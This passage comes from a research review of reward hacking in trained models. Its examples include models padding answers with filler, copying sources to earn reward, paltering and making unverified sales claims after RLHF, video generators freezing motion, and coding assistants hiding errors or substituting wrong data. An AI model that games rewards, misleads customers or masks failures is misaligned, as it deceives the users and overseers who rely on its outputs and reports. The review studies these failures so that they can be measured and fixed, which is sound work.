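Rewarding precision alone halved the unsupported claims and increased the supported ones, so deletion alone can't explain the gain. But the win rate fell, and rewarding detail as well lowered it further. Chen and colleagues found that the model had padded its answers with true but general statements that had little to do with the question. Such filler is a form of avoidance when it replaces the facts the reader wanted.

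Adding the relevance term raised the win rate above 50% but lowered precision by 1.6 points. The remedy worked by these measures, although putting a heavy weight on detail brought the problem back. The measures are all automatic, because the team considered human checking too expensive.

The independent rerun by Amatya and colleagues was less encouraging. In its original setting, precision on biographies rose by only about one point, and the number of supported claims fell. The rerun used a tenth of the original training steps and adjusted only a small set of added weights, so it is weak evidence of what the full procedure would do. On the team's common benchmark, none of the five methods was clearly better than the untrained model. Only the method of Chen and colleagues had a significant gain that wasn't an artifact of very short answers, a small one of 1.7 points on a biography score that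 combines precision and coverage and ignores irrelevant claims.

There is little sign that this short rerun taught the model to add more filler, meaning true but irrelevant claims. Amatya and colleagues show that the reward rises with the number of such claims in a biography, and they describe this as reward hacking. But 36% of the retrained model's biographies contained them, the bottom of the range for methods that answer at length (36–46%). Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision on biographies by 4 points for the retrained model and 7 points for the untrained one, and on more general requests by 15 and 13 points. So filler inflates the precision of nearly any long answer.

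These drops are upper bounds because the model that judged relevance often removed relevant claims. In the same audit of 300 claims, it was correct on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. The team recommends reporting relevance-adjusted scores with claim counts and refusal rates. It also suggests rewarding only claims that are relevant and supported, but has not tried this in training.

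### Copying the source

Many search assistants first retrieve passages and then write an answer based on them. Developers can reward such a model for the share of its sentences that the passages support. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, point out that a sentence copied from a passage is supported almost by definition. If $\rho$ is the share of sentences that the model copies, and $s_c$ and $s_a$ are the shares of copied and self-written sentences that the checker finds supported, the reward is

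$$R=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a)$$

If $s_c=98\%$ and $s_a=90\%$, a model that starts copying half of its sentences raises its reward from 90% to 94%, even though the sentences it still writes itself are no more reliable than before.

They trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward and tested it on ambiguous factual questions. A sentence is "empty" if the question alone supports it, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. The last column is a score for whether the answers contain the expected facts.

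| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| Support reward | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6 |
| With a penalty for drifting from the starting model | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |

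Copying doesn't hide errors, because a copied sentence is as reliable as its source. The harm, shown in the last column, is that the model earned a nearly perfect reward with 14-word answers that left out much of what people had asked for. Each penalty then stopped one such behavior but led to another. With the copying penalty, the model declined about two thirds of the questions. It had declined only 6% of the same questions before training, so most of those refusals can't be honest reports that the passages lacked an answer.

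Their remedy rewards each sentence separately. A sentence earns a reward only if the passages support it, the question alone does not, and less than half of its wording is copied. Training then compares each sentence with all the others the model wrote for that question, so an empty sentence gets no credit for the good sentences around it.

Pham and colleagues tested the remedy on four models and five collections of questions, using a judge that played no part in training. The error rate in sentences the models wrote themselves, rather than copied, fell by a median of 38%, and the number of such sentences that were supported rose by 46%. The models did not copy more, write less or refuse more in any of the 20 combinations. Human annotators checked one model and found that its share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%.

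This is the most convincing remedy here, because it raised accuracy and coverage together and people confirmed part of the result. But its test for copying only matches strings of words, so a close paraphrase passes as original. Also, because a refusal is never rewarded, the trained models refuse less often even when the passages don't contain the answer. In those cases the judge preferred the untrained model's refusal.

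### When only inclusion counts

Rewarding a model by rubric score creates the opposite problem, because including more raises the score and adding something false or useless usually doesn't lower it. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with such a reward. The share of rubric points it covered rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but its answers became almost four times as long, and the share of sentences that were both correct and necessary fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. When GPT-5.4 compared the answers without a rubric, it chose the trained model's over the untrained model's only 3.1% of the time.

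Both padding and false statements lower precision, so the drop doesn't show how many new errors the model made. The model also didn't need to hide its errors, because the rubric hardly covered them.

Adding two general criteria to each rubric, that everything in the answer should be necessary and correct, barely helped. The win rate rose to 4.3%. Ryu and colleagues had more success with a reward they call FORK, which combines coverage and precision in a harmonic mean:

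$$\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{coverage}}{\text{precision}+\text{coverage}}$$

The harmonic mean gives 0.18 to an answer with a precision of 0.9 and a coverage of 0.1, while an ordinary average would give it 0.5, so neither quantity can make up for a low value of the other. To decide which sentences are necessary, the grader matches them to rubric points. All the sentences that address the same point share one unit of credit, so repeating a point earns no more credit.

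With this reward, coverage reached 32.5%, most of what the inclusion reward had achieved, and precision rose to 53.2%. The win rate was 68% on these questions and 74% on a separate medical benchmark. Using an ordinary average instead lowered coverage by 6 points. The remedy worked in these tests, but it depends on a grader's judgment of what is necessary, and the judgments of the grader used in training agreed only moderately with those of stronger models (a correlation of 0.53).

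### Claims made without regard to the truth

Counting supported claims misses statements that are too vague to check, and true statements that mislead. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure these. They take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced without concern for whether it is true, and they look for four forms of it:

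- **Empty rhetoric:** fluent language without substance, such as a car that "combines style, charm, and adventure".
- **Weasel words:** vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, such as "studies suggest our product may help".
- **Paltering:** true statements chosen to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks.
- **Unverified claims:** confident assertions without evidence.

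A language model, o3-mini, used descriptions of the four forms to mark which ones each answer contained. The team compared versions of Llama from before and after RLHF on three benchmarks. Marketplace has 1,200 scenarios in which a shopping assistant knows the features of three products and the customer sees only the prices. BullshitEval covers 100 assistant roles, many in sales or advice. The third benchmark consists of political questions. The table shows how much the share of answers with each form rose, apparently in percentage points.

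| | Marketplace | BullshitEval | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | +39.8 | +9.4 | +6.1 |
| Weasel words | +26.8 | +9.9 | +9.8 |
| Paltering | +57.8 | +7.9 | +4.1 |
| Unverified claims | +55.6 | +9.4 | +4.2 |

In the shopping scenarios, more than 80% of the trained model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a rise of 48%. One customer wanted the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before RLHF, the assistant correctly named a $302 model. Afterwards, it recommended a $268 model that "may meet your requirement", although the information it had did not specify that model's filter.

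#### Belief and assertion

The researchers also asked whether the model had lost track of the truth or had stopped reporting it. They estimated its belief in a statement, $p$, from the probability it gave to "yes" in a multiple-choice question, and recorded whether it asserted the statement to the customer, $y$. Their Bullshit Index is

$$\text{BI}=1-|r(p,y)|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. A model that asserts what it believes scores near 0. So does a consistent liar, whose assertions depend on its beliefs in reverse. A model whose assertions have nothing to do with its beliefs scores 1. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF.

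A simpler comparison gives a similar result. When Llama-3-8B had no information about a feature, it claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing, it still made the claim in 11.8% of cases before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards. The theory of partial views predicts this, since the customer could not check the features and rewarded good news.

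#### How far to trust the measure

The four labels are much less reliable than those two comparisons. Ten people judged each of 30 scenarios for each form, and their agreement was close to chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.03 for weasel words and at most 0.18 for the other forms. The judge matched the majority's verdict 70–90% of the time. In a follow-up study, people who saw the judge's reasoning mostly agreed with it, but Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning probably influenced people's answers.

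The judge's instructions also list "some", "many", "might" and "could" as signs of weasel words. The judge could therefore mark down an assistant for candidly writing "this might not have the feature, please check". On questions of political opinion, the judge found weasel words in 36% to 83% of the answers from five commercial and open models, though "some people argue" is often accurate when describing a disputed policy.

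It is also unclear how broadly the effect applies. The trained models came from the team's earlier study of the same shopping setting, where sellers' claims are unusually tempting. The increases on the other benchmarks were much smaller.

Effects on people's purchases give a better idea of which forms matter. In a regression on how well the chosen product served the customer, paltering (misleading with selective truths) lowered the outcome by 0.49 before RLHF and 0.89 after it. Unverified claims lowered it by between 0.5 and 0.6 both times. Weasel words had a small effect before RLHF, a reduction of 0.15, and no detectable effect afterwards. Empty rhetoric had no detectable effect either time. So the vague wording that the judge was told to look for did less damage than paltering, which a claim-by-claim check would miss.

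### Telling useful hedges from evasive ones

Counting qualifiers can't settle whether a hedge is honest, as another exchange from the shopping study shows. A customer asked which of three televisions had HDR, a feature that improves contrast, but the assistant had no information on this for any of them. Before RLHF, the assistant said so, then suggested one television anyway, adding that it wasn't certain and that the customer should check the specifications. After RLHF, it wrote that two of the three were "likely to have HDR capability". Both answers contain hedges, but the second leaves out that the information was missing and implies evidence that the assistant did not have.

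Single answers are hard to classify in this way, so researchers test many at once and check whether the model expresses more doubt when it is wrong. A common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less sure than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. A model that hedges every answer equally, or hedges none, scores 0.5, and a model that hedges all its wrong answers and none of its right ones scores 1.

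Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, applied this test to five open-weight models and 142 factual questions. They coded only the doubts that the models expressed without being asked for a confidence rating. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, which gives a score of 0.56. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged ones. The hedges therefore carried some information, but the models gave three quarters of their wrong answers without hedging.

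They also removed the key detail from each question, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined in about a third of these cases. In the rest they had to guess whom the question was about, and the share of wrong answers rose from 39% to 52%. Yet the models hedged 27% of their wrong answers to these questions, against 22% of their wrong answers to the complete questions, a difference that could be chance. Only 6% of the attempted answers mentioned the missing context or the assumption the model had made.

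Two features of the study may have lowered the figures. The models were instructed to answer "accurately and concisely", which discourages qualifications, and the coders counted statements with "likely" as plain statements.

Hedges can be much more informative than this. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) examined answers in which models stated their own knowledge separately from what their sources contained. When a Qwen model wrote that it was confident or certain, it was right 79.9% of the time. With "I believe" or "likely" it was right 41.7% of the time, and with "not sure" or "possibly" 28.3%. A Llama model showed the same order. But the Qwen model used no such phrase in 67% of its answers, and only 58.7% of those were right, so most answers gave the reader no indication of how reliable they were. Models whose hedges are informative could still disclose far more of their errors by hedging more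 often.

### Whether training rewards or punishes doubt

Well-placed hedges can help raters reject errors. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to exactly those of a system's contributions that they knew were wrong. People's acceptance of the wrong contributions fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the right ones hardly changed. In the approval formula, this lowers the false-positive rate without reducing accuracy.

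But this also means the system loses approval when it admits doubt. If acceptance were the training reward, hedging an error would reduce the model's reward, and hedging a correct contribution could reduce it more. When the system placed the hedges itself, 69% of them fell on errors. Acceptance dropped from 57% to 41% on those errors and from 87% to 49% on the correct contributions it had hedged by mistake, although the sample was too small to rule out chance.

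Reward models have a similar bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) say that a reward model that can do the task should rank a direct right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a direct wrong answer. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of answers and scored them with five reward models, including one that led a standard benchmark. All five preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer dropped by an average of 22.6%.

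This goes further than the guessing argument, in which a model gets no reward for admitting ignorance. Here a model loses reward for expressing doubt, even when its answer stays the same.

Fein and colleagues partly corrected the bias without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activations over hedged answers and over direct ones, took the difference as the direction that represents hedging, and removed that direction from the activations before computing the score. All five models then penalised hedges less. Each also tended to score the direct wording higher on questions where it ranked the answers correctly, and the hedged wording higher where it did not. The correction adds no information to the reward model, so it can encourage hedging only where the reward model is uncertain.

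Despite the bias against admitted doubt, vague answers can score well. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and language-model judges favour vague answers more than people do, and that they disagreed with people in more than half of the comparisons that tested vagueness. Training on such scores could therefore discourage "I'm not sure it was 1912" and encourage "in the early twentieth century". The vague version is less likely to be wrong, but it leaves out the model's uncertainty about the year.

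Rewards that check individual claims can instead encourage hedging, because a checker can't refute a claim the model doesn't commit to. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, penalizes captions that hedge systematically or offer alternatives such as "red or blue". A caption may hedge once per 90 words without penalty. Each further hedge multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges cut it to 61% of its original value. The penalty doesn't depend on which details are hedged, so a caption that hedges two doubtful details gets the same allowance as one that hedges two obvious ones.

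A reward can instead depend on whether the doubt was justified. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and the reward combines correctness with the Brier score, a standard penalty for misjudged probabilities:

$$c-(q-c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. The model gets an average reward of 0.40 if it claims certainty, 0.45 if it reports 50% confidence, and 0.49, the maximum, if it honestly reports 70%. It gains nothing by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and admitting it, because the reward is then 0. If the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is the square of its chance of being right, so a better answer always gets a higher expected reward. This reward requires ground truth for every answer. It also scores one confidence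 level for the whole answer, whereas a reader of a long text needs to know which of its claims are in doubt.

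## Experiments on images, video and speech

Researchers find out what a model has left out by comparing its outputs with real photographs or with other versions of the same clip, because pictures and videos don't divide into claims that a program can check one by one. In the clearest cases they have found, early image generators left out objects and recent video models lost movement.

### Objects that image generators left out

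In the late 2010s, the leading image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator, which produces images, alongside a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real photographs. The generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real, so the discriminator acts as an automatic rater of realism.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, ran a segmentation program on 10,000 generated images and 10,000 real ones. The program assigns every pixel to one of 336 kinds of object, and they compared how much area each kind covered. People, cars and fences covered less area in generated pictures of churches than in real ones. Two random samples of real bedroom photographs differed only slightly, so chance is unlikely to explain large gaps between generated and real images.

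These counts don't show whether the generator omits people or draws them so badly that the program doesn't recognise them. To find out, the researchers took real photographs with people in them and searched for the closest image the generator could produce. Searching through the whole network didn't work, so they searched only its later layers. Those layers can produce everything the full generator can and more, so the full generator can't produce anything they can't. The search recovered the generator's own images almost perfectly, which suggests that its failures on real photographs were due to the generator's limits rather than a poor search. The reconstructed churches had no large human figures in front of them, not even distorted ones.

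A likely reason the generators left people out is that a church with nobody in front of it still makes a realistic photograph, while a deformed person shows that an image is fake. The study did not test this by changing the discriminator, and limited ability also played a part. On bedrooms, the distance between generated and real object statistics was 428.4 for an older GAN and 22.6 for the newer StyleGAN, though StyleGAN still generated too few people. These generators only had to imitate a collection of photographs and were not asked for people, so the omission counts as avoidance only relative to the goal of imitation.

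### Labellers who choose slow, clean video

Video prompts often ask for the movement that goes missing from generated clips. Clips with a lot of movement tend to contain visible errors, such as bent limbs and flickering objects, and slow clips avoid most of them. *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens when people choose between the two.

They generated two five-second clips for each of 30,000 prompts and asked labellers to choose the better one based on its match with the prompt, visual quality and consistency over time. The criteria did not include the amount of movement. About 10,000 pairs had a clear winner. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred clips more likely without a separate reward model. The table shows results on 419 prompts that call for human action. "Dynamic degree" measures how many clips contain substantial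 movement.

| Training | Dynamic degree | Smoothness | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 83.7 | 93.6 | 56.3 |
| DPO on ordinary pairs | 72.6 | 97.4 | 61.2 |
| DPO on pairs with matching movement | 80.0 | 97.1 | 59.8 |
| Matching movement, one label per second | 84.7 | 97.3 | 61.5 |

For a prompt about a popping dancer, the original model deformed the dancer's limbs. After ordinary DPO the limbs were right, but the dancer hardly moved. Someone counting deformed limbs would record an improvement, even though the video lacked most of the movement, which was the difficult part of the request.

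The evidence that labellers prefer slow clips is indirect. Wu and colleagues report the preference as an observation and don't give the share of pairs in which the slower clip won. But movement fell after training on the labellers' choices and largely recovered when the clips in each pair had matching movement, as one would expect if the labels caused the drop. Wu and colleagues also cite an analysis of the data behind VisionReward, a video reward model, in which human preference correlated negatively with object movement and positively with smoothness.

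The study made each matching pair by mixing a real video with 65–80% noise and having the model restore it twice. Both versions inherit the real video's movement, so labellers can't favour a still one. With one label per pair, this method kept more movement than ordinary DPO but gave lower image quality. In over 60% of pairs, each version was better at some moment, and labelling every second separately captured these differences. The final method used a third as many labelled pairs as ordinary DPO, and people in a user study rated its clips as more dynamic and about equal in other respects. The study therefore shows that labellers' choices can improve a model's movement-heavy clips when they can't reward the model for reducing movement.

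### Rewards that score frozen clips highest

Automatic raters can have a stronger bias toward still video than people do. Wu and colleagues replaced 10,000 generated clips with a single repeated frame and compared each still version with its original. The reward model VisionReward scored the still version higher in 68–71% of cases, depending on which frame was repeated. Another, VideoReward, did so in only 18–20%. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two models combine their ratings of separate qualities. VideoReward takes a plain average, while VisionReward learned its weights from people's overall choices and, on their account, picked up people's bias that way.

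VideoReward did worse on edited video. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, studied models that change a clip on request, for example by giving a walking person different clothes. The person should keep walking in the edited clip. From each of 120 edited clips, they made three versions of the same length: one that showed every second frame twice, one that showed every fourth frame four times, and one that showed only the first frame. In 76% of cases, VideoReward gave its highest score to one of these versions rather than to the original edited clip.

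A composite reward did so in 97%. It combines scores for following the instruction, preserving the source and keeping successive frames consistent. A frozen clip is perfectly consistent because all its frames are identical. Removing the consistency term lowered the figure to 62%.

In a study, 25 raters preferred the original edit to the mildly slowed version in 96% of votes. This is consistent with the behaviour of Wu and colleagues' labellers, because the two clips here came from the same edit and differed only in movement, while the livelier clips in Wu and colleagues' experiment also tended to have more artifacts. People apparently accept stillness in exchange for fewer visible errors but don't like it for its own sake.

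Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model, rated only the frozen clips below the originals. On a scale from 1 to 7, its average scores were 3.71 for the frozen clips, 5.29 for the originals and 5.38 for the mildly slowed clips.

#### What happens under training

Li and colleagues then optimised against the composite reward in two ways. In the first, they adjusted the random noise from which a model generates a clip. The reward rose, movement fell by 55%, and the frames matched the text better than before. The design made this outcome likely, because in the second phase the researchers held the appearance scores in place and left only the consistency term to improve.

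In the second, they changed the weights of the editing model UniVideo by following the gradient of the reward. Movement fell by 28% overall and by 61% in clips that had real movement to begin with. That subset seems to have been very small, because the paper reports a one-sided sign test in which the result favoured the paper's own reward in every clip, with p = 0.016, the value for six clips out of six.

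The effect on movement also depends on the model. On CogVideoX-2b, the composite reward increased movement by 19%, while rewards based on two other measures of consistency cut it by 42% and 88%. Picking the highest-scoring of several ordinary UniVideo outputs caused no comparable loss of movement. Selection can favour a still clip only if the model has already produced one, whereas gradient training can reduce movement in small steps.

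#### Teaching the reward model about movement

Using the internal features of the researchers' own reward model, a simple classifier could tell original from frozen clips with 96% accuracy, but its accuracy for mildly slowed clips was 53%, about the same as guessing. The researchers therefore gave the reward model the differences between successive frames as an extra input and trained it to score originals above slowed versions. They also included clips with random jitter in every frame, so that the reward model would not give high scores to any movement at all. A further term kept its scores close to its earlier ratings of quality. The table shows the effect of removing each part.

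| Reward model | Prefers original to mildly slowed clip | Prefers original to jittered clip | Correlation with human quality ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 0.57 |
| Without frame differences | 47% | 67% | 0.56 |
| Without jittered examples | 100% | 53% | 0.49 |
| Without the quality term | 87% | 100% | 0.40 |

Without frame differences, the reward model matched human quality ratings almost as well as the full version did, but it could not detect mild slowing. A developer who checked the model only against human ratings of ordinary clips would have missed this weakness.

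Movement stayed close to its starting level after fine-tuning with the complete reward, rising 1% on UniVideo and 9% on CogVideoX-2b. The reward was less reliable on clips with coherent movement taken from a different video, where it agreed with the human majority 77% of the time. A model trained for longer might learn to exploit this weakness.

### A reward that changes with the generator

Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, found a similar drift in Wan2.1, a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters. Their reward model scores a compressed, half-finished version of the video, so it doesn't need every frame to be produced. Over 1,000 training steps against a fixed reward model, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while the number of test clips classed as moving fell from 49 to 20 out of 72. In another fixed-reward result from the same paper, movement had barely declined after 500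 steps but image quality had fallen from 67.9 to 60.0, so the aspect of the video that gets worse can vary.

The researchers trace the problem to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. After 500 steps, it scored generated videos at 0.753 on average and real ones at 0.554. Continually retraining the reward model on the generator's latest outputs was not enough to prevent a collapse. The share of moving clips rose to 84–90% and then, within 750 steps, fell to 17–19%.

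One reason was that training pushed the generator towards a score of 0.9, while the reward model gave both real and generated videos about 0.55, so the push for higher scores never stopped. CORE instead compares each generated video with a real one for the same prompt and stops pushing when their scores match, which happened on 44% of steps. It also pulls the generated video's internal features towards those of the real video. The reward model also learns from poor real videos, including static ones, so that looking real is not enough for a high score.

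Training from the same starting point left 57% of clips moving with the old target and 69% with the relative target. The pull towards real features added another 12 to 15 points. However, image quality in the main result fell from 67.9 before training to 64.4, and the subject's appearance became less consistent. Su and colleagues also think that the generator copied camera and object movement from the real videos. All these measures are automatic. The remedy in *DenseDPO* has better support because it preserved movement while raising image quality, and people confirmed the difference in movement.

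### Flat intonation in speech

A reward for intelligibility could have a similar effect on synthetic speech. Suppose developers reward a speech model according to how accurately a transcription program recovers the words. A lively reading and a monotone one earn the same reward if the program transcribes both correctly. If expressive readings cause even slightly more transcription errors, training favours monotone ones, and the score does not reflect the lost expressiveness.

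This argument is based on the design of the reward and includes no estimate of how often speech models flatten their intonation. An experiment to test it would have to measure variation in pitch and timing before and after training and ask listeners whether the delivery suits the sentence.

### Does preference training blur images?

Blur might seem the obvious way to hide a badly drawn hand. But its best-understood cause doesn't involve a rater at all. Suppose a model must predict a pixel's brightness $x$, and training minimises the average squared error of its prediction $\hat{x}$. That error is

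$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-\hat{x})^2\big]=\operatorname{Var}(x)+\big(\mathbb{E}[x]-\hat{x}\big)^2$$

which is smallest when $\hat{x}$ is the average of all the values the pixel could have. If a dark hair crosses the pixel in half of the possible images, $x$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Predicting either value has an average error of 0.5, and predicting grey has an error of 0.25. Across a whole image, the result is a soft smear wherever the details are uncertain. Most current image generators also train on squared errors, but they build an image in many small steps. Each step narrows down the possible images, so the final one can be sharp.

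The evidence that training on human preferences adds blur is weak. The clearest example of blurring under a learned reward comes from Su and colleagues, who also trained their generator without the usual additional training on real videos. In that run, the clips were blurry by step 15, showed grid patterns by step 24 and collapsed by step 100, while the reward approached its maximum. This is reward hacking, but a person would notice the damage at once.

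A subtler case comes from virtual try-on, in which a model shows a person wearing a chosen garment. *When Rubrics Fail* (Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues, 2026) reports, from visual inspection, blurred garment details in images from a model trained with rubric scores. Its explanation of the cause is a guess. The case is also weak evidence about human taste, because the reward came from a language model applying a checklist. With rubric training, the team's automatic count of weighted errors fell from 6.02 to 5.60 for garments photographed flat, but not for garments worn by another person (5.49 to 5.53).

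Training an image model on checklists can also remove detail from its images. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model only for including what the prompt requested, and its images lost detail and some of the requested style. When they added a reward for leaving out unrequested content and applied it to every prompt, one image's background became plain white, which can't fail a check for unwanted objects. Limiting this reward to prompts that called for strict adherence raised the model's win rate against its untrained version from 60% to 64%.

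Preference rewards often push models toward added detail rather than blur. Ban and colleagues found that training on preference alone added generic decoration. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) shows images that became over-detailed and noisy as their score from a preference-trained reward model rose. In the video experiment by Wu and colleagues, ordinary DPO raised the image-quality score, which blur would normally lower.

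Training on human preferences could plausibly make generated skin smoother, but the evidence is indirect. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that several reward models trained on human preferences give higher scores to attractive faces. If smoother skin raises a face's score, training a generator on these scores could encourage it. But the paper found this bias in scores for edited photographs, which doesn't show what a generator learns from such scores.

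### Visible errors that reward models miss

Many image errors remain visible after training. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image model Janus-Pro with several rewards. One predicted human preference, one used an object detector to check for requested items, and one used a language model to judge how well the image matched the prompt. The preference reward led to garish colours, and the other two to simpler scenes centred on the requested objects. Under every reward, the images still contained distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body with a bear's head.

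To see why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one that people had marked as containing artifacts. They measured how often eight existing reward models scored the clean image higher, counting each tie as half. The results ranged from 39% to 68%, where guessing gives 50%. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, since it checks for objects such as a chair and can detect one even if its leg is twisted.

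This limits how far the theory of concealment applies to images. If the reward is the same for a normal and a duplicated limb, the generator has no incentive to repair or hide the duplicated one. Avoiding an error raises the reward when the rater notices the error but doesn't notice what disappears with it. The video labellers met both conditions because they saw the deformed limbs and accepted the loss of movement.

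As a remedy, Hong and colleagues built a reward model to detect artifacts. They refined the instructions of a small vision-language model using about 200 example images, and it ranked 80% of the pairs correctly. Adding it to the preference reward raised the smaller Janus-Pro's realism score from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered its aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. GPT-4o gave these scores, and the direct evidence that artifacts became rarer consists of example images. Because the detector still misranks some pairs, training could also favour the artifacts it misses.

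Ban and colleagues found the same problem with stronger generators and far more human data. They trained a reward model on about 5 million votes and used it to train FLUX.2, a 32-billion-parameter image generator. When this was the only reward, its score kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell, and some images lacked content specified in the prompt. Even the best version won only 51% of comparisons with the original model according to one judge and 42% according to another.

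Combining the preference reward with checks for requested and unwanted content raised the first figure to 64%. The team then examined 205 of this model's failures and found two recurring faults: garbled text that nobody had requested, and photographic realism in place of a requested illustration style. They wrote a detector for each and used it as a veto. If $z$ is an image's preference reward, and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise, the new reward is

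$$\bar{z}=z-v\,\max(z,0)$$

The veto removes any positive preference reward from an image the detectors flag as faulty and adds nothing for a clean one, so the generator can't raise its reward just by satisfying the detectors. The win rate was 63% with the veto and 53% when the team instead gave points for passing the detectors.

The veto did not raise the overall win rate above that of the model without detectors, though more of its wins came from clean text. Averaging the weights of the two models gave a win rate of 66%. In blind votes by real users, this combined model gained 69 rating points over the original FLUX.2, equivalent to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The votes are good evidence that users prefer the new images, but they came from the same website as the reward model's training data, so the voters may overlook the same errors as the reward model.

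## Generated code that fails without showing an error

A deformed hand is visible to anyone who looks closely at a picture, but a wrong number in a program's output looks like any other number. Programs usually protect their users by stopping when something goes wrong. In Python, a missing file or column raises an exception, which halts the program and prints an error message unless other code catches it. This function adds up one month's sales:

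```python
def monthly_sales(path):
    table = pd.read_csv(path)
    return table["sales"].sum()
```

If June's file has no "sales" column, the program stops and names the missing column. There are several ways to get rid of the crash without finding the data:

```python
# Swallow the exception
for path in files:
    try:
        total += monthly_sales(path)
    except Exception:
        pass          # June drops out of the total

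# Return a default value (inside monthly_sales)
if "sales" not in table:
    return 0          # June counts as zero

# Invent data (inside monthly_sales)
if "sales" not in table:
    table["sales"] = np.random.normal(100, 20, len(table))
```

If true sales were 100 every month, the first two versions would report 1,100 for the year instead of 1,200. The third would report a total that looks complete but changes every time the program runs. Dropping June is avoidance, and counting it as zero or inventing a figure for it is masking. Catching an exception is often right. For example, a web server should keep running when one request fails. The failure becomes silent when the program presents its result as complete and nobody learns that something went wrong.

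Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) describes a crash in Vendetect, the security company's program for analysing code repositories. A developer asked Claude for help. Claude blamed a complicated recursive function and submitted an extensive change with a plausible explanation. The crash disappeared, but so did the program's output. The engineer who had written the function noticed this only after running the new version, which also failed the unit tests.

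Tests don't always catch such failures. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) analysed 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that Wu built with Claude's help and runs. The system had 4,286 unit tests, but in about 70% of cases a person found the failure by reading the output. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. In one, the code couldn't find a configuration file and ran without a filter for five days. Its unit tests passed because they put the file where the code expected it. These cases show how errors can escape tests, but Wu selected only silent failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

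### A request that no code could satisfy

Jamie Twiss, who runs the credit-analytics company Carrington Labs, tested what models do when data is missing and no change to the code can supply it. In *AI Coding Assistants Are Getting Worse* (IEEE Spectrum magazine, January 2026), Twiss describes a short Python program that loads a table and tries to add 1 to a column, `index_value`, that doesn't exist. Twiss sent the error message to nine versions of ChatGPT, ten times each, and asked for corrected code without commentary.

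| Model | Results of ten attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Three explained that the column was probably missing. Six added code that would raise an error or write an error message into the new column. One repeated the original code. |
| GPT-4.1 | Nine listed the table's columns and suggested in a comment that the user check them. |
| GPT-5 | All ten added 1 to the row number instead. |

GPT-5's program runs and fills the new column with numbers, but they are meaningless if `index_value` was supposed to hold something else. Twiss saw a similar but less consistent trend in Anthropic's models, and suspects that developers train models on whether users accept the code. Inexperienced users may accept it as soon as it runs.

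The prompt makes the result hard to interpret. Asking for code without commentary rules out the most natural way to disclose a problem, although GPT-4 sometimes ignored that instruction and GPT-4.1 put its warning in a comment. Tables in pandas, the library used, also have a built-in row index, so a model could reasonably guess that `index_value` meant that index. A name like `credit_score` would have made the substitution much harder to defend. Ten runs show that these versions respond differently to this one request, but not that newer models write code that fails silently more often in general.

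### Do AI-written files swallow more errors?

Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, proposes that training on people's ratings causes silent failures, because raters penalise a crash more than a wrong result. Suppose a rater gives no credit for a crash, notices a wrong result with probability $d$, and gives partial credit $v$ to a program that stops with a clear explanation. If an unnoticed wrong result earns full credit of 1, a silent failure earns $1-d$ on average. Training then favours it over the clear explanation whenever

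$$1-d>v$$

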